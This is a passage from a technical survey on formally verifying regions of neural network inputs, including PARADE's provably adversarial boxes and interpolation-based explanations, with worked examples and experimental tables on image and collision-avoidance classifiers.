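*Scalable Inference of Symbolic Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of the method, which learned from sampled points where to cut. The paper also shows why this is difficult, using an adversarial region that is a box from 0 to σ in each of d features, inside a box from 0 to 1. Even a learner that knows the directions of the region's sides needs an average of 1/(σ^d(1 − v)) random samples in the worst case to place one side so that it keeps a share v of the region. With σ = 0.9, 784 pixels and half the region kept, that is more than 10^36 samples. The final version, presented at the machine-learning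 conference ICLR in 2022, gets the cuts from the verifier instead.

### From scattered attacks to a proved box

PARADE works as follows:

1. Run attacks and collect many adversarial examples with the same wrong label.
2. Fit the smallest box around them.
3. Ask the verifier for a linear lower bound L on g over the box, and compute the minimum m of L. If m ≥ 0, return the box.
4. Otherwise, shrink the box until the minimum of L is at least −p, for a chosen p between 0 and −m. Go back to step 3.

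In the experiments with changes to pixels, step 1 collected 5,000 examples from two gradient-based attacks. The starting box usually contains harmless points too, because it includes everything between the examples. *Generating provably robust adversarial examples* (Dimitrov, 2022) points out that the box can also miss parts of the adversarial region that the attacks never reach. In the two-input network, attacks that find (0, 1), (0, −1) and (2, 0) give the full box of allowed inputs, which includes the original input (0, 0).

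The method works with any verifier that returns a linear bound. Dimitrov and Singh's group used DeepPoly, which propagates linear bounds much as CROWN does. For an uncertain unit, DeepPoly uses a lower line of slope 1 if u > −l and slope 0 otherwise.

### The linear program

Write the new box as lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ and the bound as L(x) = a·x + b. The minimum of L over the box uses the lower end lⱼ for every positive coefficient and the upper end uⱼ for every negative one. The shrinking step is therefore the linear program

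maximise Σⱼ (uⱼ − lⱼ)

subject to Σ over aⱼ > 0 of aⱼlⱼ + Σ over aⱼ < 0 of aⱼuⱼ + b ≥ −p,

with each new interval inside the old one.

The objective is the sum of the widths because the volume, which is their product, is not linear. Moving one end of an interval inwards by a small amount reduces the total width by that amount and raises the bound by |aⱼ| times as much. The program therefore shrinks the interval of the feature with the largest |aⱼ| first, down to a single value if necessary, before it shrinks the next one.

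A box with a width of zero has no volume. For rotations, scaling and similar changes, which involve only three or four parameters, PARADE maximises the sum of the logarithms of the widths. This sum is the logarithm of the volume, and it falls without limit as any width approaches zero. The problem is no longer linear, so PARADE solves it approximately by gradient steps.

### How much to cut at once

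With p = 0, L is at least 0 on the whole of the new box, so one cut finishes the job. But the verifier computed L for the old box, and the linear relaxation is usually tighter on a smaller one. A cut that looks necessary at first may turn out to be too deep. PARADE therefore sets

p = c·(−m), with c between 0 and 1,

so that each cut removes only part of the shortfall −m. A value of c close to 1 gives small cuts and many rounds.

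On the adversarial side of the two-input network, shrinking the box more cautiously cannot certify a larger area. DeepPoly gives L = 2x1 − 1 over the full box, with a minimum of −1 at x1 = 0. Setting p = 0 moves the left edge to x1 = 0.5 and certifies an area of 3, the maximum for a convex set.

With c = 0.65, the first cut moves the edge to 0.175, the second to 0.289 and the third to 0.363. After k cuts the edge is at (1 − 0.65^k)/2, which approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, and the verifier rejects all of these boxes. PARADE therefore sets p to 0 once it falls below a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, this happens at the eleventh cut, which moves the edge to 0.5.

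Small cuts do help on the safe side, where the verifier has to use the looser upper lines. For example, suppose the starting box is 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −0.5 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5, and the goal is to find a part where g is never positive. The first bound is g ≤ 1.5x1 − 0.25, so a single cut with p = 0 leaves x1 ≤ 0.167. With c = 0.65 and the same threshold, the bound tightens after every cut, and the process ends after nine cuts at x1 ≤ 0.307. This raises the certified area from 0.17 to 0.31. The box is safe up to x1 = 0.5, but this relaxation cannot prove safety beyond x1 = 0.309.

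The result also depends on the starting box. If x2 ranges over the full interval from −1 to 1, the x2 terms of the two units cancel, so the upper bound still depends only on x1 and the linear program never narrows x2. The verifier cannot prove any box of full height safe unless its width is zero. PARADE therefore fails, even though the box 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.5, −0.5 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5 is safe.

Dimitrov and colleagues measured the effect of c on a large MNIST network, with images scaled by up to 20 per cent and shifted by up to one pixel. The attacks had found 46 candidate regions.

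| c | Regions proved | Mean number of rounds | Mean time | Median size (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 25 | 1.6 | 264 s | 10^59 |
| 0.55 | 36 | 2.9 | 333 s | 10^52 |
| 0.65 | 42 | 4.5 | 441 s | 10^64 |
| 0.75 | 44 | 6.7 | 585 s | 10^67 |
| 0.85 | 44 | 10.6 | 871 s | 10^113 |

A region's size is the number of distinct images it contains. Raising the value from 0.75 to 0.85 did not increase the number of regions proved, but it made the median region far larger. They chose 0.65 for most experiments of this kind as a compromise with running time.

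### Soundness and convergence

PARADE is sound because it returns a box only if the verifier has proved that every point in it is adversarial, so the result is as reliable as the verifier. Poor attacks or a badly chosen c can make the box small or make the search fail without affecting soundness.

Convergence needs an assumption about the verifier. Let X be a box inside a larger box Y, and let L_X and L_Y be the bounds that the verifier computes for them. Dimitrov and colleagues call a verifier objective-monotonic if, for all such boxes,

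minimum of L_X over X ≥ minimum of L_Y over X.

In other words, on the smaller box X, the bound computed for X is never worse than the bound computed for Y. The shrinking step ensures that the old bound is at least −p on the new box, so by the assumption the new bound is too. The new shortfall is therefore at most p, which is c times the old one. The shortfall shrinks exponentially until p falls below the threshold, and then one last cut with p = 0 gives a box that the verifier accepts. This argument limits the number of rounds but not how small the box becomes, and it assumes that the last cut does not leave the box empty.

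In the pixel experiments, c started at 0.99 and fell by 1 per cent each round. Under the guarantee, about 30 cuts reduce the shortfall by 99 per cent. The same reduction would take 459 cuts if c stayed at 0.99.

Most practical verifiers, including DeepPoly, are not objective-monotonic. The two-input network shows this for DeepPoly. On the small box 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.6, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ −0.3, the pre-activation of h1 lies in [−0.5, 0.3], so DeepPoly changes the slope of that unit's lower line from 1 to 0. The bound becomes x1 − x2 − 1, and its minimum of −0.2 is too low to prove that the small box is adversarial. The bound from the full box, 2x1 − 1, does prove it, because its minimum on the small box is 0.

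Dimitrov and colleagues report that the assumption holds for most boxes in practice. A verifier could also keep the old bound whenever it is better, as with PREMAP's splits. This would guarantee the same rate of convergence without the assumption.

### From the box to a polytope

Once PARADE has a proved box U, it can search for a larger polytope P between U and the starting box O. It starts again from O and adds linear inequalities until the verifier accepts the remaining region.

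Some of the inequalities come from the score margins. For each rival label, the verifier gives a linear lower bound on the margin, and requiring that bound to be at least 0 defines a half-space. With these inequalities alone, the method made good progress for a few rounds and then almost stopped, because the verifier kept returning nearly the same ones. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore add two more for every hidden unit whose state is uncertain. One requires the lower bound on the unit's pre-activation to be at least 0, which would fix the unit as on. The other requires the upper bound to be at most 0, which would fix it as off.

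A unit cannot be both on and off, and either inequality might cut into U. PARADE avoids both problems by loosening every inequality until it just clears the box. If h(x) ≥ 0 is the original and h_min is the minimum of h over U, the replacement is

h(x) ≥ min(0, h_min).

Every point of U satisfies this by construction. P is the set of points in O that satisfy all the loosened inequalities, so it contains U and lies inside O.

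For example, let O be the full box of the two-input network and U the part with x1 ≥ 0.5. Fixing h1 as on requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0. The minimum of x1 + x2 on U is −0.5, so PARADE relaxes the inequality to x1 + x2 ≥ −0.5, which removes only a triangle of area 0.125 from the corner of O at (0, −1). PARADE relaxes the inequality that would fix h1 as off to x1 + x2 ≤ 3, which removes nothing. The final polytope cannot be larger than U, because no convex adversarial region in this network is larger than U.

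A polytope takes longer to verify than a box because each minimum over it requires solving a linear program, and DeepPoly needs two such programs for every uncertain unit. PARADE saves some of this time by first identifying the units that are uncertain on O and solving the programs only for those.

### Boxes centred on the input

The idea of giving each feature its own width is older than PARADE. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, centre a box on a correctly classified input x and let each feature j change by up to εⱼ. They choose the widths by solving

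maximise Σⱼ log εⱼ, subject to a proved margin of at least δ over every rival,

where δ is a small positive constant. Their method bounds each uncertain ReLU with two parallel lines, so that the final bound is a function of the widths with a gradient they can compute. An augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a growing penalty for violating the constraint, then adjusts all the widths together. If the result still violates the constraint slightly, they multiply every width by 0.99 until it doesn't.

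With the labels exchanged, this method can start from the adversarial point (1, 0) of the two-input network. The largest box centred there containing only adversarial points is 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.5, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, with an area of 2. The parallel lines are too loose to verify this box, because the lower line has slope u/(u − l) rather than 1. The largest box that can be verified with them extends 0.41 either side of the centre in x1 and has an area of 1.66, which is 51 per cent of the adversarial region. The centred square covers 31 per cent and PARADE's box covers 92 per cent.

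The gain from separate widths depends on how the network was trained. Liu and colleagues compared the largest uniform width they could certify with the geometric mean of the separate widths, on images with pixel values from −1 to 1.

| Dataset and training | Uniform width | Separate widths (mean) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| MNIST, on adversarial examples | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
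| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST, on adversarial examples | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN, on adversarial examples | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Even a ratio of 1.13 multiplies the volume by about 10^42 over 784 pixels.

The widths also show which features a network relies on. For a network trained on adversarial examples to tell 1s from 7s, the widths were small around the horizontal stroke that only a 7 has and large along the vertical stroke that both digits share. With ordinary training, the widths looked like noise. The box's proportions varied little from image to image. The cosine similarity between two images' widths averaged 0.977 with ordinary training and 0.996 with adversarial training, compared with about 0.75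 for random lists. Liu and colleagues suggest using the typical proportions as a starting point for new images.

### Results on images

Dimitrov and colleagues tested PARADE on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, excluding those the network misclassified. Each pair of an image and a wrong label for which the attacks succeeded counted as one candidate region. A method succeeded on a candidate if it proved a region containing more than 1,000 images. The baseline was uniform shrinking, which narrows the starting box evenly without using the verifier's linear bound to decide where to cut.

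| Network | Neurons | Candidates | Proved by uniform shrinking | Proved by PARADE | Median size, uniform | Median size, PARADE | Mean time, PARADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 1,610 | 53 | 41 | 53 | 10^24 | 10^121 | 114 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 32 | 31 | 32 | 10^339 | 10^494 | 74 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 29 | 15 | 28 | 10^9 | 10^137 | 880 s |
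| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 44 | 28 | 44 | 10^360 | 10^486 | 113 s |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 36 | 26 | 36 | 10^380 | 10^573 | 404 s |

Across all five networks, PARADE failed on one candidate, while uniform shrinking failed on 53. PARADE also took less than half as long on the MNIST networks. The success rate covers only images on which the attacks succeeded, because the others never become candidates.

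On two of the networks, the one with eight layers of 200 units and the large convolutional one for MNIST, PARADE's starting boxes had shortfalls of more than 1,000, and its shrinking step made no progress. Dimitrov and colleagues first shrank these boxes uniformly until the shortfall was below 100, then ran PARADE from there. They suspect that relaxation errors build up in deep and wide networks.

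The polytope version succeeded on the same candidates. It raised the mean time from 404 to 610 seconds on the large CIFAR-10 network, and from 114 to 1,556 seconds on the eight-layer network. The gain in size is uncertain because counting the images in a polytope is computationally hard. The median polytope for the large CIFAR-10 network contains between 10^573 images, the number in the box inside it, and 10^654, the number in the smallest box around it.

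Dimitrov and colleagues also adapted Liu's method to adversarial regions and compared it with PARADE, giving both methods the same starting boxes and about 200 seconds per region. PARADE proved all 84 candidates and Liu's method proved 76, with median sizes of 10^184 and 10^46, respectively. The test used a single fully connected network for MNIST, and Liu and colleagues had designed their method for safe boxes around an input, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two would rank on that task.

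### Rotated, scaled and shifted images

PARADE can also search over the parameters of a geometric change, such as the angle of rotation and the degree of scaling. It uses the verifier DeepG, which computes a polytope containing all the images that a range of parameters can produce. The baseline divided the parameter range into a finer grid and tried to verify each cell without shrinking it. Across nine combinations of network and transformation, PARADE proved 356 of 392 candidates and the baseline proved 33, in broadly similar time.

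Most of these results are unions of boxes. In nearly every test, PARADE split the starting range into two pieces, shrank each separately and added up their sizes.

The reported sizes count the images inside DeepG's polytope. For one small CIFAR-10 network they exceed 10^599, although the region has only three parameters. The proof covers all of these images, but most of them are not rotated, scaled or sheared versions of the original, because the polytope is an outer approximation of the set of images the transformation can produce.

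### How large is 10^573?

Dimitrov and colleagues measure the size of a box by counting how many of the discrete levels used in digital images lie within each pixel value's interval, then multiplying the counts. This product grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so two sizes are comparable only if the boxes have the same number of inputs. Taking the nth root, where n is the number of inputs, removes this effect.

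| Network | Inputs | Allowed change | Levels allowed per input | Average levels in the median box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 784 | 0.045 | 23 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 784 | 0.12 | 61 | 4.3 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 784 | 0.05 | 25 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 3,072 | 0.006 | 3 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 3,072 | 0.008 | 5 | 1.5 |

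The fourth column assumes the usual 256 levels and ignores the limits at black and white, which leave some inputs with fewer levels. The averages are geometric means.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 inputs. An allowed change of 0.008 is two levels up or down, so each input can take five levels and the neighbourhood holds about 5^3072, or 10^2147, images. The median box holds 10^573 of them, an average of 1.5 levels per input. A box would hold the same number if 820 inputs kept all five levels and the other 2,252 were fixed at one value. Such an uneven split is likely because the linear program narrows one feature as far as it can before starting on the next. The headline figure for MNIST is smaller, at 10^494, but that box leaves much more room per input.

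The box therefore contains about one in 10^1574 of the images in the neighbourhood. Its coverage of the adversarial region is unknown because the region's size is unknown. A box could cover most of the region and still contain only a tiny share of the neighbourhood.

In practice, the width of each interval matters more than the total. Dimitrov and colleagues hoped that large regions would yield adversarial examples that still work after being photographed, when lighting and sensor noise alter every pixel. An interval of one or two levels allows almost no such variation.

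There is other evidence that the boxes help against noise. Randomised smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. An attack's strength against this defence was measured based on how strongly the vote favours a wrong class. The centres of PARADE's boxes were on average two to six times as strong as the individual attacks used to build them. The centres of boxes proved by uniform shrinking were only 26 to 59 per cent as strong as the centres of PARADE's boxes.

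### Regions that only look adversarial

Sampling takes much less computation than verification. It supports the claim that a region is adversarial by drawing random points from the region and checking what share of them fool the network. Dimitrov and colleagues used an established method of this kind to find ranges of rotation, scaling and shearing in which at least 90 per cent of samples were adversarial. It found 24 such regions, in which an average of 95.5 per cent of samples were adversarial, while PARADE proved 44 regions adversarial on the same task.

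They then drew samples from a sub-box at the corner of each sampled region closest to the original image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 regions, fewer than half of these samples were adversarial, and in 9 regions none were. With three parameters, such a sub-box takes up a thousandth of the region, so it could be entirely harmless without visibly changing the average. Failures matter most in this corner because it contains the region's smallest changes to the image. Someone who looked only at the average would not see that these changes were often harmless, and would conclude that small changes are enough to fool the network.

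With more inputs, sampling can miss every exception. In the early version of their work, Dimitrov and colleagues drew 100,000 uniform samples from the starting box for one MNIST image, and all of them were adversarial. A search aimed at likely exceptions found 4,601 non-adversarial points in the same box, and the verifier accepted what remained of the box only after five cuts.

A guarantee can also be probabilistic by design. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) uses the mathematics of randomised smoothing to construct a distribution of inputs, such as a Gaussian around a chosen point, with a proved lower bound on the probability of fooling the network. The method only needs to query the network, so it works even when the weights a verifier would need are unavailable. But the bound applies to the distribution as a whole, so any given point in it may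 fail to fool the network.

### Later work

PARADE is limited by its verifier. Dimitrov and colleagues say this puts networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, out of reach, and they expected PARADE to benefit directly from better verifiers. Such verifiers have since appeared, including α,β-CROWN. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it still certifies a box by the minimum of a linear lower bound, which is all that PARADE requires. If that bound fails to certify the box, α,β-CROWN splits the box and can check tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It could therefore accept boxes that DeepPoly rejects, and PARADE would need fewer cuts.

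*Out of the Shadows* (2025) also shrinks a set of inputs step by step. Its verifier translates the unsafe outputs back into conditions on the inputs and discards whatever is provably safe, whereas PARADE discards everything it cannot prove to be a failure. If nothing remains, the network is safe on the whole set. Otherwise, what remains is an outer approximation of the failures.

Boxes with separate widths are also used to state what a network should do. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) uses them to specify the inputs on which training should enforce a property. These boxes can surround individual data points or cover a range of the input space unrelated to any particular point. As with the collision-avoidance networks, people choose the box before training, and the method does not search for one.

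*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) is the closest related work outside security research. It looks for changes to a person's data that would reverse a model's decision and would still reverse it after any small further change. This produces a region of acceptable changes, from which the person can pick one that is achievable. The method alternates between proposing a point and searching for a nearby one that does not reverse the decision. It works for decision trees and tree ensembles as well as neural networks.

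## Regions extracted from a proof

PARADE starts with a set that is too large and shrinks it until a proof succeeds. Other methods start with a single input, prove that the network must give it its label, and keep only the conditions that the proof uses. Every input that meets these conditions gets the same label, so they describe a certified region.

### Dropping units from an activation pattern

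A full activation pattern fixes the state of every hidden unit, although the label may depend on only a few of them. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use partial patterns, which list some units as on, some as off, and leave the rest open. Dropping a unit from the pattern removes a condition, so the set of matching inputs can only grow. Their algorithm works as follows:

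1. Run the network on the input and record the full pattern.
2. Ask a verifier whether the pattern alone forces the label. If it doesn't, add the class inequalities to the full pattern and stop.
3. Otherwise drop whole layers, starting with the last, until the verifier finds an input that matches what is left but gets a different label.
4. Put back the layer just dropped and try to drop its units one at a time, restoring a unit whenever the proof fails without it.

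This takes no more verifier calls than the number of layers plus the number of units in the largest layer. A network with ten layers of ten units, for example, needs at most 20.

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. For the input (1, −1), the second layer's states are unnecessary because they follow from the first layer's, but the states of both first-layer units are needed. The result is the wedge x1 > x2, x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Without the second inequality, the region would include the point (4, 3), which the network labels differently.

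For the adversarial point (1, 0) of the network h1 + h2 − 1, the algorithm stops at step 2. Both units are on at (1, 0), but they are also on at the safe point (0.25, 0), so the activation pattern doesn't determine the label. The result is the polytope of area 2.75 on which the network is exactly linear, which leaves out the two corner triangles that could be added to it.

The algorithm can drop much more for some inputs than for others. On a digit classifier with ten layers of ten units, one pattern for the digit 6 needed only the first layer and one unit of the second, and 3,904 training images matched it. One pattern for the digit 9 needed all 100 units and matched a single image.

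### When a partial pattern is convex

A partial pattern describes a convex set if, for every unit it includes, it also includes all the units that feed into that unit. The pre-activation of each included unit is then a linear function of the input throughout the set, so each unit contributes one linear inequality. The algorithm keeps patterns in this form by dropping later layers first.

If a pattern leaves out the earlier units, the set it describes can have any shape the network can produce. Suppose the two-input network had a second-layer unit with pre-activation h1 + h2 − 1. The pattern "this unit is on" would describe the whole adversarial region apart from ties, and that set is not convex. Gopinath and colleagues use the term "layer property" for a pattern that lists units from only one layer. They show that such a pattern always describes a union of convex sets, one for each way of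 setting the units in earlier layers on or off.

Layer properties cover many more inputs. For a collision-avoidance network with six layers of 50 units, a pattern in the fifth layer matched 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs. Decision-tree learning found the pattern by looking for combinations of unit states that predict the label in the data, and a verifier then had to check it. The proof succeeded only after two rounds of adding units back to the pattern. The pattern was also split into convex pieces, and 3,600 of them were proved at about a minute each.

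### Fitting a box inside

A convex pattern can have hundreds of inequalities, so Gopinath and colleagues use a linear program, much like PARADE's shrinking step, to look for a box inside it. The program maximises the total width of the intervals lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ while requiring each inequality to hold at the corner of the box where it is hardest to satisfy.

For the polytope at (1, 0), the constraints are l1 + l2 ≥ 0, l1 − u2 ≥ 0 and l1 ≥ 1/2. The largest box is 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, with an area of 2, or 62 per cent of the adversarial region. The point (1, 0) is on the box's left edge.

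The same method gave readable ranges for the collision-avoidance network. In one box, the network always advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder's distance is between 13,670 and 25,541, its bearing between 1.87 and 2.19, its heading between −3.14 and −3.13, one aircraft's speed between 571 and 811, and the other's between 600 and 943. But 18 of the 20 boxes printed in the paper fix at least one of the five features at a single value and so have no volume. This may be partly because the program searches only between the smallest and largest values of each feature among the recorded inputs that match the pattern.

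The method also works on misclassified inputs. Gopinath and colleagues started from an image of a 1 that a network classified as a 2, and computed a box from which they could draw many more images that the network misclassified in the same way. They suggest that developers could retrain the network on such images.

### Patterns for a whole class

A pattern can also come from many inputs. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) record how often each unit is on across the training images of one digit. The pattern lists a unit as on if it is on for at least a fraction δ of the images, as off if it is off for at least that fraction, and otherwise leaves it open. A verifier then checks that no input matching the pattern can get another label. The table totals their counts for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

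| δ | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Lowering δ adds units to the pattern, which makes it more specific. Geng and colleagues report that a verified pattern can cover up to 84 per cent of test images. That figure matches the count for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99. The average over all digits at that setting is 78 per cent.

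Patterns built this way contain many units that the proof doesn't need. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove them with an algorithm called Coarsen, which tries to drop each unit in turn and puts it back if the verifier rejects the result. This takes up to one verifier call per unit. A second version drops random groups of units, which takes far fewer calls if the final pattern is small. A third uses attacks instead of a verifier. If an adversarial example differs from the pattern in exactly one listed unit, that unit has to stay, because without it the pattern would include the example. If they differ in several units, at least one of these has to stay, and the method keeps them all. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so a verifier still has to check the final pattern.

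In one two-dimensional slice of a collision-avoidance network's input space, certified boxes around three reference points covered 4.2 per cent of the region with the advice "weak left". A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.4 per cent, and Coarsen raised this to 32.4 per cent. Unlike the algorithm of Gopinath and colleagues, Coarsen can drop a unit in an early layer while keeping a later one that depends on it, so the resulting set may not be convex.

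### Craig interpolation

With activation patterns, the boundaries of the certified region can only lie where some unit switches state. A proof can also provide other boundaries, and the standard way to extract them is Craig interpolation. If two statements A and B cannot both be true, a Craig interpolant is a statement I that follows from A, conflicts with B, and mentions only variables that occur in both. Program verifiers use interpolants to find conditions that hold every time a loop runs, as Rümmer (2026) explains in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*. Gopinath and colleagues had already used layer properties in a similar way, as an intermediate step in a long proof, which cut the time to verify one collision-avoidance property from 31 minutes to 7.

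Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, apply interpolation to a single classified input s. They choose

A: the input is s,

B: the input is in the allowed domain, the network computes its scores, and the label is different from that of s.

A and B conflict because B requires a different label from the one the network gives s. A contains only input features, so the interpolant I does too, leaving out the hidden units. The interpolant follows from A, so it is true at s. It also conflicts with B, so every allowed input that satisfies it gets the same label as s. The allowed inputs that satisfy I therefore form an inner approximation of the region with that label.

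A can be a single point or any set already known to have the right label, such as a certified box. The interpolant then describes a region that contains all of A.

### Farkas' lemma

The interpolant comes from the proof that A and B conflict, and for linear inequalities such a proof always has the same simple form. Farkas' lemma states that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when multiplying some of them by positive numbers and adding the results can give a false statement, such as 0 ≤ −1. *Farkas' Lemma and Motzkin's Transposition Theorem* (Bottesch, Haslbeck and Thiemann, 2025) gives computer-checked proofs of the lemma and of a more general theorem that also covers strict inequalities.

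At s = (1, 0) in the two-input network, A states that x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. B includes h1 ≥ x1 + x2 and h2 ≥ x1 − x2, because a ReLU's output is never below its pre-activation. It also includes h1 + h2 < 1, because the wrong label loses. Adding these three inequalities from B gives

2x1 < 1.

A implies x1 ≥ 1, so 2x1 ≥ 2. The two results contradict each other, which completes the proof. The proof doesn't require knowing whether any unit is on or off, or the value of x2.

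The Farkas interpolant is the part of the sum that comes from A. Here it is 2x1 ≥ 2, or x1 ≥ 1, which certifies an area of 2. The hidden units h1 and h2 occur only in B, and they cancel when the inequalities from B are added. A variable that occurs on only one side always cancels within that side, because the full sum contains no variables.

Geometrically, the interpolant is a hyperplane that separates A from B. According to *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016), the solver can read the multipliers directly from the table its linear-programming method maintains, so computing the interpolant takes almost no computation once the proof exists.

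### Stronger and weaker interpolants

The line x1 = 1 passes through s, but the proof would also work with a line further to the left. The dual interpolant uses the part of the sum that comes from B. This part must hold whenever the label is different, so its negation guarantees the label. Negating 2x1 < 1 gives x1 ≥ 1/2, which certifies an area of 3, the most that any convex set can certify in this network. Any threshold between 1/2 and 1 is also valid. The halfway threshold, x1 ≥ 0.75, certifies an area of 2.5.

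Labbaf and colleagues test five variants, named by logical strength. A stronger formula excludes more inputs and so certifies a smaller region. "Strong" is the Farkas interpolant, "weak" is its dual, and "mid" is halfway between them. "Stronger" keeps the conditions from A separate where possible instead of adding them up. "Weaker" does the same with B and then negates the result.

The region also depends on which proof the solver finds. In the example, the solver could use h2 ≥ 0 instead of h2 ≥ x1 − x2. The inequalities from B then add up to x1 + x2 < 1, which contradicts x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ 0. The following table compares the two proofs.

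| Variant | Region from 2x1 < 1 | Area | Region from x1 + x2 < 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | x1 ≥ 1 | 2 | x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ 0 | 1 |
| Strong | x1 ≥ 1 | 2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 2 |
| Mid | x1 ≥ 0.75 | 2.5 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 2 |
| Weak | x1 ≥ 0.5 | 3 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 2 |
| Weaker | x1 ≥ 0.5 | 3 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 2 |

With the second proof, s lies on the line x1 + x2 = 1, so the strong and weak versions coincide. The user chooses the variant but has little control over the proof.

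The "stronger" variant is the least useful here. If A fixes every feature, each condition can stand separately, and the region stays close to s. In the experiments of Labbaf and colleagues, this variant left every feature at its original value.

### Which variants give convex sets

The proofs above treat the constraints as one list of inequalities that must all hold at once, so most variants give a single half-space. Usually, though, the solver has to split some ReLUs into their on and off cases, prove the conflict in each, and consider each rival label separately. Under the rule Rümmer gives, the combined interpolant is the conjunction ("and") of the interpolants for the separate cases if the alternatives belong to B, and their disjunction ("or") if the alternatives belong to A.

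When A is a single input, all the alternatives belong to B. The strong, mid and weak variants then give an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. The "stronger" variant only adds half-spaces to it.

The safe side of the two-input network shows how this works. Let s be the original input (0, 0), so that B now states that the wrong label wins or ties, h1 + h2 ≥ 1. The cases are:

| Units on | Sum from B | Weak interpolant |
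|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 2x1 ≥ 1 | x1 < 1/2 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | x1 + x2 < 1 |
| h2 only | x1 − x2 ≥ 1 | x1 − x2 < 1 |
| neither | 0 ≥ 1 | no condition |

The three conditions together describe the entire safe trapezoid, except for the edges where the labels tie. The halfway version gives the same shape at half the size, with a quarter of the area. The strong version gives x1 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0. The only allowed input that satisfies all three is the starting point, (0, 0), so this version certifies no other input.

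The "weaker" variant can lose convexity. If the sum from B splits into two inequalities, negating them gives a region where at least one fails, which is a union of half-spaces. The rule for combining cases also has a dual, which Labbaf and colleagues note produces disjunctions where the ordinary rule produces conjunctions. They recommend the ordinary rule for formulas that people have to read.

### Reduce and Capture

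An interpolant from a proof with many cases can contain dozens of inequalities, and the label may not depend on all of them. The Reduce strategy passes the inequalities and B to the solver and obtains an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all hold at once. It discards every inequality outside the core. Removing inequalities can only enlarge the region, and a convex region stays convex.

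Reduce also works on regions from other methods. The polytope at (1, 0) is defined by the limits of the box and three inequalities, x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and x1 ≥ 1/2. Of the three, only x1 ≥ 1/2 is needed to rule out the other label. Discarding the other two recovers both missing triangles and raises the area from 2.75 to 3.

A core can still contain unnecessary inequalities. A thorough version of Reduce tests them one by one until it can remove no more, which gives much shorter formulas but takes many more solver calls. In the experiments, it finished for only one of three networks, a classifier of heart-attack risk with a single hidden layer of 50 units.

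Capture answers a narrower question: how do a few chosen features together determine the label? It leaves the condition on the chosen features in A and moves the conditions on all the others to B. The interpolant then mentions only the chosen features, and the other features keep their original values. For example, the formula

2x1 + x3 ≥ 7, x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 2, x3 = 1

describes the same set as

x1 ≥ 3, x1 − x2 ≥ 1, x3 = 1,

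but the second form, which Capture produces when it focuses on x1 and x2, shows directly how these two are related. Labbaf and colleagues used it to plot, for the heart-attack classifier, how pairs of features such as age and blood pressure jointly determine the result.

The region is a slice of the input space and has no volume. If Capture focuses on x1 in the two-input network, x2 stays at 0 and the weak variant certifies the line segment from (0.5, 0) to (2, 0). This result does not cover inputs with any other value of x2.

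### Fixing some features and freeing the others

Most verified explanations take a simpler form. Each is a set of features for which fixing their values guarantees that the label stays the same, however the other features vary within a given range. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) calls such a set a sufficient explanation, and a minimal one if no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

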